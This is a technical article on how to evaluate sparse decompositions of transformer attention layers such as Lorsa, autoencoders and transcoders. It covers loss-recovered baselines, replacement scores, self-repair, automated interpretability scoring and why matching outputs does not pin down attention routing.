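Splicing tests routing only when the decomposition computes its own attention pattern. Autoencoders and multitoken transcoders use the original heads' routing, so they can score 100% without describing it. Splicing in a Lorsa layer, or just a rebuilt attention pattern, makes the loss depend on the decomposition's own queries and keys.

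### The ablation baseline

Loss recovered depends heavily on what replaces the layer's output in the ablated run. Replacing it with zeros removes the constant part of the output as well as the information that varies with the input, and later layers may rely on the constant part. Mean ablation keeps the constant part by substituting the layer's average output. Substituting noise, or the layer's output on an unrelated text, can do extra damage by feeding misleading information to later layers. The figures below are invented for a layer where the intact loss is 3.00 nats and the spliced loss is 3.02 nats.

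| What replaces the layer's output | Ablated loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Output on an unrelated text | 3.25 | 92% |
| Zeros | 3.20 | 90% |
| Average output | 3.10 | 80% |
| The constant that gives the lowest loss | 3.08 | 75% |

The last row uses the method from *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, where Li and Janson argue that it measures a component's importance better than other ablations do. It is the strictest of the constant baselines, because no other constant leaves a smaller gap to recover. Zero ablation can be very lenient. In this example, a reconstruction that always outputs the average would recover 50% of the loss relative to zero ablation, even though its FVU is 1.

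For many attention layers, ablation raises the loss only slightly, which makes the ratio unstable. If splicing in the decomposition raises the loss by 0.02 nats, the score is 96% when ablation raises it by 0.50 nats, but only 33% when ablation raises it by 0.03. A paper should therefore report both increases in nats next to the percentage.

### Autoencoders on attention outputs

Kissane and colleagues reported loss recovered relative to zero ablation in 2024, for an autoencoder on every attention layer of GPT-2 Small.

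| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 20 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 8 |
| Loss recovered (%) | 99 | 78 | 90 | 84 | 88 | 85 | 82 | 83 | 76 | 83 | 85 | 89 |

Average recovery over the twelve layers is 85%. On layer 6 of the larger Gemma-2B, the autoencoder recovered 75% with 90 active features. These were good results for such sparse descriptions, but the percentages don't show which splices damage the model most. For example, if removing layer 0 raised the loss by 3 nats, the missing 1% would be 0.03 nats. If removing layer 8 raised it by 0.05 nats, the missing 24% would be 0.012 nats.

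In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of every layer in Alibaba's open models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. For the smaller model, they used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features with a target L0 of 80 or 160. In both models, reconstructions of the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved the model's predictions better than reconstructions of the attention outputs did. The paper plots the loss changes without listing their values, so the size of the gap can only be estimated.

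Explained variance would not have predicted this order. In Qwen3-4B, the attention autoencoders explained a large share of the variance and those on MLP outputs in the middle layers explained notably less, yet the MLP reconstructions harmed the model less. In Qwen3-1.7B, doubling L0 barely changed the explained variance but generally improved the loss. The additional features evidently carry little variance but still matter for later layers.

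The team suggests that errors in attention outputs do more harm downstream because these outputs are more closely tied to interactions between tokens, but it did not test this explanation. A small rise in loss from ablating the layer can't explain the result, because the metric is a change in loss and not a share of the ablation gap. Nor can attention to the wrong tokens within the spliced layer, because the original heads have already moved information between tokens before the autoencoder is applied. However, an autoencoder's errors can reach the queries and keys of later layers and make the original heads there attend to the wrong tokens.

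At the same L0, the attention autoencoders with 65,000 features preserved predictions less consistently from layer to layer than those with 16,000. The team guesses that the larger dictionaries split stable features into narrower and less consistent ones.

### How averaging dilutes routing errors

Attention does much of its distinctive work on a small share of tokens. Suppose a Lorsa layer attends to the wrong token in some rare situation, and this costs 2 nats on one token in 1,000. A cost of 2 nats is severe, since it divides the probability of the correct token by more than seven. But the average loss rises by only $2/1000 = 0.002$ nats. If ablating the layer costs 0.10 nats, then

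$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{0.002}{0.10} = 98\%.$$

In practice, ordinary reconstruction error would hide even the missing 2%. An overall score of 85% on this layer would correspond to a loss increase of 0.015 nats, more than seven times the increase from misrouting.

The verdict changes when researchers compute the score only on tokens that depend on routing. For a set $S$ of such tokens,

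$$\text{loss recovered on } S = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_S[L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{orig}}]}{\mathbb{E}_S[L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{orig}}]}.$$

If $S$ contains just the misrouted tokens, and ablating the layer also raises the loss by 2 nats on each of them, the score falls from 98% to 0%, because the decomposition does no better on these tokens than having no layer. Even if only a quarter of the tokens in a test set triggered the error, the loss would rise by 0.5 nats, which would be hard to overlook.

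Three kinds of text supply suitable tokens:

- **Repeated sequences.** A run of random tokens appears twice. The model can predict the second copy only by finding the matching place in the first, so the loss on the second copy tests induction.
- **Name retrieval.** A passage mentions several people and ends where one particular name must follow. The useful measure is the probability of the right name relative to the other names, because a head that reads from the wrong person raises a wrong name.
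- **Multiple choice.** The model has to answer with the letter of the correct option. Shuffling the options prevents a fixed preference for one position from looking like correct routing.

If the repeated sequence in these tests is always 50 tokens long, a replacement head that attends a fixed distance back will predict the second copy perfectly, even though the original head matches tokens by content. Varying the length exposes this shortcut. The replacement may still predict the right token from other wrong causes, and if a wrong cause always occurs together with the right one, no selection of tokens will reveal the error through the loss.

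### Replacing many layers at once

When researchers replace a single layer with its decomposition, the earlier layers are intact, so the decomposition receives the kind of input it was trained on. When they replace many layers, each replacement receives a residual stream that contains the errors of earlier replacements. If each of 18 replacements added 0.02 nats to the loss and the increases summed, the total increase would be 0.36 nats. The true increase may be larger, because later replacements receive inputs less like their training data.

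Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured the problem for MLPs in *Circuit Tracing*. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. On an 18-layer model, their largest version had 10 million features, an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88. When it replaced every MLP, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The team had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The loss of agreement is still large for a reconstruction error that looks modest, and the model kept its original attention layers.

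*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* distinguishes "reconstruction", how closely a substitute matches each layer's output, from "replacement", how closely the whole substituted model matches the original. It measures replacement by KL divergence and top-1 accuracy. Its transcoders had a middling FVU compared with substitutes built from the MLPs' own neurons, but a substantially higher KL divergence than any of them. Part of that gap may come from training, because the study trained the corrections in its neuron-based substitutes partly to reduce KL divergence.

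Errors from attention decompositions also accumulate across layers. When Kamath and colleagues tried building attribution graphs from multitoken transcoders and attention-output autoencoders, these errors came to dominate the graphs. The team switched to autoencoders on the residual stream, which reconstruct the whole vector separately at each layer.

Complete replacement models replace the most of the original model, since they combine Lorsa layers with MLP transcoders. For each Lorsa node, the graphs on Neuronpedia list the query and key features that contribute most to its attention, individually and in pairs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced these graphs in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* but gave no loss or KL figures for the replacement model.

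Those figures would be informative because a complete replacement model without error corrections can't use any of the original attention patterns. A routing mistake in one layer alters the next layer's inputs and can affect the prediction through many later computations. But a poor loss wouldn't show whether routing, copying or the MLP transcoders caused it. Replacing only the attention layers, and then only the MLPs, would narrow down the cause.

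A good loss would not prove that the patterns were right either. *Reaching Every Position Without Searching* (2026) replaces some of the 28 attention layers of Qwen3-0.6B with a sparse wiring between positions, then trains only the new layers. With two layers replaced, the loss was 0.038 bits per character above that of a control with the same two attention layers trained further. With up to eight replaced, the modified model still did slightly better than the original model, which had no further training. The new layers are a substitute for attention, not a decomposition of it, and the extra training clearly helped them. But they show that a model can predict text about as well while moving information between tokens differently. The choice of reference matters here as well, because the control kept improving as more of its attention layers were trained, from 3.67 to 3.10 bits per character,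 while the version with sparse wiring did not.

### Local replacement models

Because full replacement loses so much accuracy, attribution graphs usually describe a local replacement model, which holds for only one prompt. Researchers run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns and normalisation factors. They then run the version with transcoders, keeping these quantities fixed and adding an error term $e = y - \hat y$ to each reconstructed MLP output $\hat y$. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also distinguishes between full and local models in this way.

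Since $\hat y + e = y$ at every layer and token, the local model reproduces the original's activations and predictions exactly. Its loss recovered is 100% and its KL divergence is zero, and this would be true even if the transcoder's features were random directions. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. So they test their graphs by steering features and checking the effects.

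With agreement guaranteed, the remaining question is how much of the prediction the features explain and how much the error terms supply. Two scores measure this. The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the predicted token. If $A_{v,u}$ is the direct effect of node $u$ on node $v$, one first takes absolute values and scales the inputs of each node to sum to one, then adds up paths of every length:

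$$\hat A_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}, \qquad B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I.$$

The replacement score is the total influence of the embeddings on the predicted token $t$, or $\sum_{e} B_{t,e}$ over all embedding nodes $e$. Every path starts either at an embedding or at an error term, so the score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the prediction through features alone. The completeness score is the average fraction of a node's immediate inputs that does not come from error terms, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the prediction.

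Suppose the predicted token gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets 70% of its input from embeddings and 30% from another error term. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. Completeness is higher because it counts the 80% and the 70% separately instead of multiplying them along the path. On one prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Paths through separate transcoders are longer, so error can enter at more points.

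*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four types of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B, averaging scores over 100 prompts. The types differ in how they choose the active features.

| Type | L0, all layers | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
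| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU has the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid the error terms. Replacement scores therefore need to be reported alongside L0, just as reconstruction errors do.

The graphs treat attention patterns as constants, so a feature that only directs attention has no edge, and leaving it out lowers neither score. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns. In another prompt, a sentence mentions Aunt Sally and a later one breaks off after "Aunt". The graph links "Sally" directly to the prediction but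 omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", and such a graph could still have a replacement score of 1.

The choice of prompts can remove such cases from the evaluation. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts in which the correct next token had not already appeared. This filter sensibly avoids trivial predictions, but it also excludes induction and most retrieval of names, where routing matters most.

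### Self-repair

When a head fails, heads in later layers sometimes compensate. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect. Kamath and colleagues suspect it in their experiments on the Aunt Sally prompt with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", they had to alter the keys of roughly 3–10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They think that once one head stops attending to the name, a later head that had ignored it starts attending to it.

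This compensation can mask a routing error in a spliced layer. Suppose the misrouting from the dilution example would add 2 nats to the loss on each affected token, but later heads fetch the right information and remove 1.5 of those nats. The average increase falls from 0.002 to 0.0005 nats, and loss recovered rises from 98% to 99.5%, although the spliced layer is as wrong as before. Self-repair also reduces the loss of the ablated run, which makes the layer look less important and lowers the score. Because the two effects shift the score in opposite directions, correcting it requires measuring both. Kamath and colleagues altered heads deliberately, and the smaller errors of a decomposition may trigger less compensation.

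One remedy is to hold the later attention patterns at their original values during the spliced run. He et al. do something similar when they search for the Lorsa heads responsible for a task. They remove one head and let the effect pass only through MLPs and the residual stream. This prevents later heads from compensating, though MLPs still could.

Freezing later patterns can also hide real damage. In induction, an earlier head records at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt", and a later head uses this record to find "Sally". If the decomposition misroutes the earlier head, it disrupts the later head's attention, but freezing that attention at its original value hides the disruption. Researchers can run the spliced model both ways. A higher loss with frozen patterns points to self-repair, while a higher loss with free patterns means the error has spread to the routing of later layers.

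## Automated interpretability scores

A decomposition explains a layer only if people can tell what its parts do. Output error and model loss don't measure this. The original attention layer, treated as a decomposition of itself, has no error, yet most of its heads have several unrelated roles. Automated interpretability scores measure how well short descriptions of the parts predict their activity. Language models write and test the descriptions. In *Sparse Transformer*, two models reached the same validation loss, but the descriptions predicted the activity of one model's neurons far better than the other's (0.866 against 0.605, where guessing gives 0.5).

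### Explain and predict

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the method for GPT-2 neurons. The method works the same way for any unit with an activation, such as an autoencoder feature or a Lorsa head.

1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record the unit's activation on every token.
2. A language model, the explainer, reads some passages with their activations and writes a short explanation, such as "words for family members".
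3. A second model, the simulator, reads the explanation and other passages without activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
4. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a$ and the predictions $\hat a$:

$$\text{simulation score} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, \hat a)}{\sigma_a\, \sigma_{\hat a}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so predictions of 0, 5 and 10 for activations of 0, 1 and 2 score 1. A low score can result from a weak explainer. When OpenAI announced the work, it noted that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did.

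Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model must predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the model reads whole passages and judges which ones activate the unit. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the unit activates on those tokens. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the SAEBench detection score as accuracy, the share of test passages that the model classifies correctly.

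Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of each method with Llama 70B as the judge, and compared the scores with human ratings of 81 explanations.

| Method | What the model predicts | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Activation on each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the unit | $588 | 0.59 |
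| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are right | $676 | 0.69 |

Detection and fuzzing therefore match human judgement about as well as simulation does, and they need so much less compute that checking every unit in a large dictionary becomes practical. The two scores also catch different mistakes. For example, if a unit is active on "bank" only in texts about rivers, the explanation "the word 'bank'" may score well on fuzzing because it names the right token, but it will score worse on detection because it also fits passages about finance.

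Scores also depend on the choice of examples. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from the strongest activations were concise but failed on weaker ones, and testing only on strong activations misses this failure. Balanced test sets can also make explanations look more accurate than they are. Suppose an explanation correctly classifies 90% of both active and inactive passages, and the unit is active in one passage in 1,000. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the explanation would fit 90 of the 100 active ones and 9,990 inactive ones. Its detection score on a balanced test set would be 0.9, but fewer than 1% of the passages that fit the explanation would activate the unit.

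### What there is to score in an attention unit

Researchers can score an attention unit's activation at the query position like that of any other feature. Because this activation comes from particular earlier tokens, they can also ask the explainer to describe those tokens. They can identify the tokens using the z pattern for a Lorsa head, or its counterpart, direct feature attribution, for an autoencoder feature.

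Each entry in a z pattern is an attention weight times a value, so different weights and values can produce the same entry. A weight of 0.5 on a token with value 2 contributes 1, and so does a weight of 1 on a token with value 1. The table shows three invented heads that can read only two tokens, "Potter" and the first token of the text. The first token's value is zero for all three heads.

| Head | Weight on "Potter" | Value of "Potter" | Weight on first token | z pattern ("Potter", first token) |
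|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| B | about 1 | 1 | about 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1, 0 |

The three heads have identical z patterns, but their QK circuits score the tokens differently. Head A gives both tokens the same attention score. Head B gives "Potter" a higher score, by at least 4.6 if its attention weight is to exceed 0.99. Head C scores the first token higher by 2.2. In heads A and C, the OV circuit selects "Potter" because it is the only token with a value worth copying. Even a head that spreads its attention evenly over a hundred tokens would have a z pattern with a single peak if only one of them had a non-zero value.

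Direct feature attribution has the same ambiguity. Summing it over heads can also hide attention altogether, because a contribution of 1 through one head cancels a contribution of −1 through another.

He et al. acknowledge that z patterns depend on queries, keys and values together, but in their prompt to the explainer they call the contributions an "attention map" and ask what the head attends from and to. The explanations are therefore worded as claims about routing, even where the values produced the pattern. Giving the explainer the attention weights and the values in separate columns would remove the ambiguity with little extra work.

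### The Lorsa evaluation

He et al. compared Lorsa heads with autoencoder features, using dictionaries of the same size trained on the attention outputs of Pythia-160M. GPT-4o served as both explainer and simulator. For each unit, it was given the eight contexts with the highest activations and summarised the pattern in one sentence. It then predicted a value from 0 to 10 for each token in eight more contexts, four with top activations and four chosen at random. The random contexts test whether an explanation also predicts when a unit is inactive. A parallel test replaced activations with contributions from source tokens, comparing z patterns with direct feature attribution.

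Each group contained 100 units. Two kinds of test in each of 12 layers gave 24 comparisons. At the 5% level, Lorsa's mean was significantly higher in 6 comparisons, the autoencoders' mean was significantly higher in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. The team concludes that the two methods are comparably interpretable.

This reading is fair, though there is some uncertainty about the ties. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 tests, so some of the nine differences are probably real. But with 100 units per group, a difference in means must reach about 0.28 standard deviations to be significant, so either method could have a modest advantage in a comparison reported as a tie. Parity is still a good result for Lorsa, given its harder task.

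Scores for both methods fell in deeper layers. He and colleagues suggest that later units may have more unrelated meanings, or that the scoring method may capture long-range dependencies poorly. In Paulo and colleagues' autoencoders for larger models, scores were lower in the earliest layers and then stayed roughly constant. This is weak evidence against the idea that deeper units generally have more unrelated meanings, but the models and scoring methods differ too much to settle the question. Comparing scores for units that read nearby tokens with scores for units that read distant ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

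Scores for individual units are less trustworthy than the group means. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation for autoencoders on Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the autoencoder's architecture for less than 7%. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as often as expected by chance, or less. Rewording the explanations made little difference, so the scores do reflect meaning once the examples are fixed.

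These results give reason not to compare Lorsa's scores with those in other papers. The problem is much smaller within the Lorsa evaluation, because both methods went through the same procedure. Repeating the evaluation with several draws would show how many of the six wins and three losses persist.

### High scores with the wrong routing

The procedure compares an explanation with the activations of the decomposition's own units. It does not use the original layer's queries, keys or attention patterns, so a unit that reads from the wrong tokens can still score well.

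Suppose an original head, at the end of a sentence about a gift, attends to the person who hasn't yet received anything. A Lorsa head trained to replace it attends instead to the most recent name, which is often the same person. The explanation "attends from the end of a sentence to the most recent name" predicts the Lorsa head's z pattern almost perfectly but is wrong about the original head. The Lorsa head may even score higher than a correct replacement would, because its rule is easier to put into words. Researchers who choose between decompositions by interpretability alone will tend to favour those that simplify the routing.

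Some papers obscure this limitation with their wording. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) calls detection a measure of "faithfulness", meaning that the explanation is faithful to the feature. This doesn't establish that the feature is faithful to the model. The difference matters because a layer has many possible decompositions. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports that autoencoders differing only in their random seed shared just 30% of their features, for a dictionary of 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B. An interpretability score can't show which of two such dictionaries is closer to the features the model uses, because it only measures how well explanations match each dictionary's own features.

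### Autoencoders on random transformers

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a score that detects learned computation should be low for it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised all the weights in some models and all but the token embeddings in others, and also used the weights saved before training began. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token had a consistent vector.

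They sampled 100 features per autoencoder and measured fuzzing by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. On the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. On the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower. The smallest model's result agrees with a 2023 Anthropic result, where interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

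Features of the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A random network still gives the same word similar vectors each time it appears, and an autoencoder can learn this pattern. An explanation such as "active on the word 'file'" is also easy to write and test. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models but not in randomised ones, so this simple statistic showed a difference that the interpretability scores did not.

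The result prompted a debate over whether autoencoders learn anything meaningful. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one reply pointed out that the sampled features of random models in the paper's appendix were all single-token features, which are the easiest to explain. Another reported that interpretability researchers considered the results valid but partly a product of the scoring pipeline. A third blamed evaluation methods and expected features from random networks to look much worse on inspection. These replies defend autoencoders by accepting the criticism of the score. Heap and colleagues similarly don't deny that autoencoders capture more from trained models than from random ones, but they argue that a high average score doesn't prove it.

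Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. Their autoencoders with feature directions held near random starting points scored 0.88 on detection, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. The score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder could still learn under this constraint. When they fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. For Lorsa, this suggests that the score would fall if a head's activations were incoherent but would barely change if its output direction were wrong.

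Neither experiment involved decompositions of attention layers. A more direct control would randomise only a layer's query and key weights, train Lorsa on the modified layer, and score Lorsa's z patterns. If the scores hardly fell, a high score would not be evidence that Lorsa had recovered learned routing.

### Why pairs of features are harder to judge

An explanation of routing must cover pairs of features, one at the query and one at the key. A 256-token text has 256 positions at which to test a single feature, but 32,896 pairs of positions at which to test a feature pair, because each token can attend to itself and to every earlier token. Few of these position pairs activate any given feature pair, which makes it difficult to choose a fair test set.

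Suppose a test contains 50 pairs of positions with both the query and key features and 50 random pairs, nearly all with neither. An explanation that describes only the query feature will classify almost every pair correctly. If the 50 negatives instead have the query feature but not the key feature, its accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance. The test therefore needs some negatives that lack only the query feature and others that lack only the key feature. Random contexts, like those in the Lorsa evaluation, rarely include such pairs.

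Mistakes also accumulate, so a judge that recognises each feature correctly 90% of the time gets both right only 81% of the time if the errors are independent. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer 32-token excerpts, which would leave out the source token whenever a head reads from further back.

Some pairs of query and key features can't be explained separately. He et al. describe a Lorsa head that predicts "you" by induction. Its query features indicate that the current token is some word X, such as "thank" or "with", and its key features indicate that the current token is "you" and the previous one was X. Separate explanations would list the same words for both sides but omit the requirement that X be the same word on both. A judge who had only those lists would expect "thank" to attend to the "you" in "with you" as readily as to the one in "thank you".

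## Why matching outputs does not fix the routing

The examples of misrouting so far have been hypothetical, so they don't show how much misrouting is possible when outputs match. At a single position in a long text, a lot is possible, because infinitely many attention patterns produce exactly the same output. Training a decomposition on many texts removes much of this freedom. The freedom that remains depends on regularities in the text, and experiments on trained models suggest that it is not negligible.

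### Counting the patterns

An attention head at a given position can read $n$ tokens. It puts weight $a_j$ on token $j$ and copies that token's value vector $v_j$, which has $d$ components.

1. With the values fixed, the head's output depends on the pattern only through the sum $r = \sum_j a_j v_j$.
2. Other weights produce the same $r$ only if they satisfy $d$ linear equations, one for each component.
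3. The weights must also sum to one, which adds another equation.
4. The original pattern solves these $d+1$ equations in $n$ unknowns. All the solutions together form a flat set of at least $n-d-1$ dimensions.
5. The softmax gives every token a positive weight, so a small enough step from the original pattern within this set keeps all the weights positive.
6. Any positive weights that sum to one are the softmax of their own logarithms, so there are attention scores that produce them.

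The head therefore has infinitely many alternative patterns whenever $n$ is larger than $d+1$. With 64-dimensional values and 1,024 tokens, these patterns form a set of at least 959 dimensions. A Lorsa head copies a single number from each token, so the set has at least 1,022 dimensions for a text of 1,024 tokens, the length used for Lorsa on Llama-3.1-8B.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that different attention weights can produce the same output. They also noted that if a head puts all its weight on one token, there may be no other weights that give the same output. Softmax never puts all the weight on one token, but when it comes close, there may be little scope to change the weights without changing the output.

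The number of dimensions counts the directions in which a pattern can change, but not how far it can go. For a head that copies one number from each token, a simple bound helps. Suppose one token has the highest value $M$, every other token has a value of at most $m$, and the output is $r$. Then the weight on the top token is at least

$$\frac{r-m}{M-m}.$$

With $M=10$, $m=1$ and $r=9.1$, the head must put at least 90% of its weight on that token, however long the text is. The output therefore nearly determines where such a head attends. If several tokens share the highest value, the output determines only their combined weight. This probably applies to the Lorsa head that predicts "you". A token's value for this head depends mainly on whether the token is "you", so the "you" in "thank you" and the one in "with you" have similar values, and the output can't show which of them the head attended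 to.

### A three-token example

Suppose that a head copies one number from each token and can read three tokens with values 2, 0 and 1. The original layer attends equally to the first two tokens, while a decomposition attends only to the third. Both output 1. (A softmax can't produce weights of exactly zero, but it can come as close as one likes.)

| Values | Output with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Output with weights (0, 0, 1) |
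|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6, 2, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 0, 5 | 1 | 5 |

The error stays at zero as long as the third value is the average of the other two. Even a million training texts would not expose the mistake if they all obeyed this rule. If the third value becomes 5, the outputs are 1 and 5. Such rules are plausible in a transformer because attention layers write weighted averages into the residual stream. For example, if an earlier head at the third token attended equally to the first two, the third token would carry roughly their average.

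One response is to look only at the part of a pattern that affects the output. Brunner and colleagues call this part effective attention and compute it by removing every component of the pattern that the values cancel out. In the example, both patterns have the effective attention (0.4, 0, 0.2). These weights also give an output of 1, but they don't sum to one, and in other cases some may be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, called efficient attention, whose weights are always nonnegative and sum to one.

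In BERT, a text encoder, effective and raw attention were identical on texts of fewer than 64 tokens, 64 being the dimension of the value vectors. Their correlation fell as texts grew longer. In the middle layers, raw attention had a peak on the separator token that effective attention lacked, so attention to that token contributed nothing to the output. These projections help to find which tokens mattered to an output, but they can hide an attention sink, and they can't be used to check routing because they assign identical weights to the two patterns that the check must distinguish.

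### An older debate

Before sparse decompositions existed, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top, mostly on text classification and question answering. They shuffled the attention weights on each text, and they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. Shuffling often made little difference to the output, and the search often found very different weights. For one negative film review, the original weights made "waste" look responsible for the verdict and the alternative weights made "was" look responsible, though the prediction was the same.

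However, moving the attention did change the prediction when a hospital record indicated diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words carried nearly all the evidence in these records. This fits the bound above, because if only a few tokens have the decisive value, the output determines the weight on them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, while a real model computes its weights with the same parameters for every text. So they trained whole models to make the same predictions as before with different attention weights. This also worked, but the resulting attention patterns were less extreme than those from the text-by-text search. They also used each model's attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, and measured that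 network's F1 score, a combination of precision and recall.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the alternative weights were much worse guides than the original ones, and on the film reviews they were worse than no guidance. On the fourth task, anaemia, they were just as good as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the original tasks barely need attention. For sorting news articles, fixing all the weights at equal values lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960. Alternative patterns are easy to find in such a case, and they are weak evidence about models that depend on attention.

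A replacement layer such as Lorsa is closer to the second experiment than to the first, because the same query and key weights have to work on every text. But Wiegreffe and Pinter rewarded their models for attending differently, while Lorsa's training neither rewards nor penalises departures from the original patterns.

### What shared weights rule out

The strongest reply to the counting argument is that it covers only one position at a time. A Lorsa layer for Pythia-160M has 18 million parameters, and its training text comes from a pool of 800 million tokens. The layer has to match 768 output numbers at each token, or up to about 600 billion conditions in total. A wrong pattern that happens to match the output on one text will fail on others, and training will usually eliminate it.

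But the conditions constrain less than their number suggests, because many of them repeat each other. In the three-token example, every text obeys the same rule. Lorsa also satisfies the conditions only approximately, and an FVU of around 11% leaves room for errors in routing. The remaining errors will tend to be those that match the correct routing on nearly all ordinary text, so they are the hardest to find by testing on more of the same text.

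The way a head computes its scores also restricts the patterns it can produce. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so the rank of the table of all scores in a text (its number of independent rows) is at most $d_k$, the length of the key vectors. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out that the proof by Brunner and colleagues ignores this limit. They constructed 1,000 alternative sets of patterns for each of several film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. Every set gave the right outputs but required a score table of a higher rank than 64-dimensional keys can produce.

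This test may understate the freedom, because a random draw from a large space will almost never hit a low-rank solution, even if many exist. Bhardwaj and colleagues themselves proved that, before the softmax, alternative scores within the rank limit always exist when the text has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions. They conclude that attention patterns are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues thought, but still not unique. The rank limit is also weaker in language models that read only earlier tokens. Nearly half of the entries in the score table then don't affect the output, so they can take whatever values keep the rank low.

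Shorter keys would tighten the limit, and they did not reduce accuracy in small text classifiers. On film reviews, accuracy was 0.884 with one-dimensional keys and 0.803 with the usual 64 dimensions. Shortening the keys would be difficult in Lorsa, which performed badly with short keys.

Training one layer at a time also restricts a decomposition. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) makes this argument about transcoders, which must reproduce the original model's activations after every layer. Two sorting programs can work very differently, but if their memory must be identical after each step, they are probably the same program. The argument is convincing for an MLP, which has a single nonlinear step between its input and output. An attention layer has several steps, from scores to pattern to output, and Lorsa is trained to match only the output. Applying the same principle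 within the layer would require matching the patterns as well.

### Lorsa with three starting points

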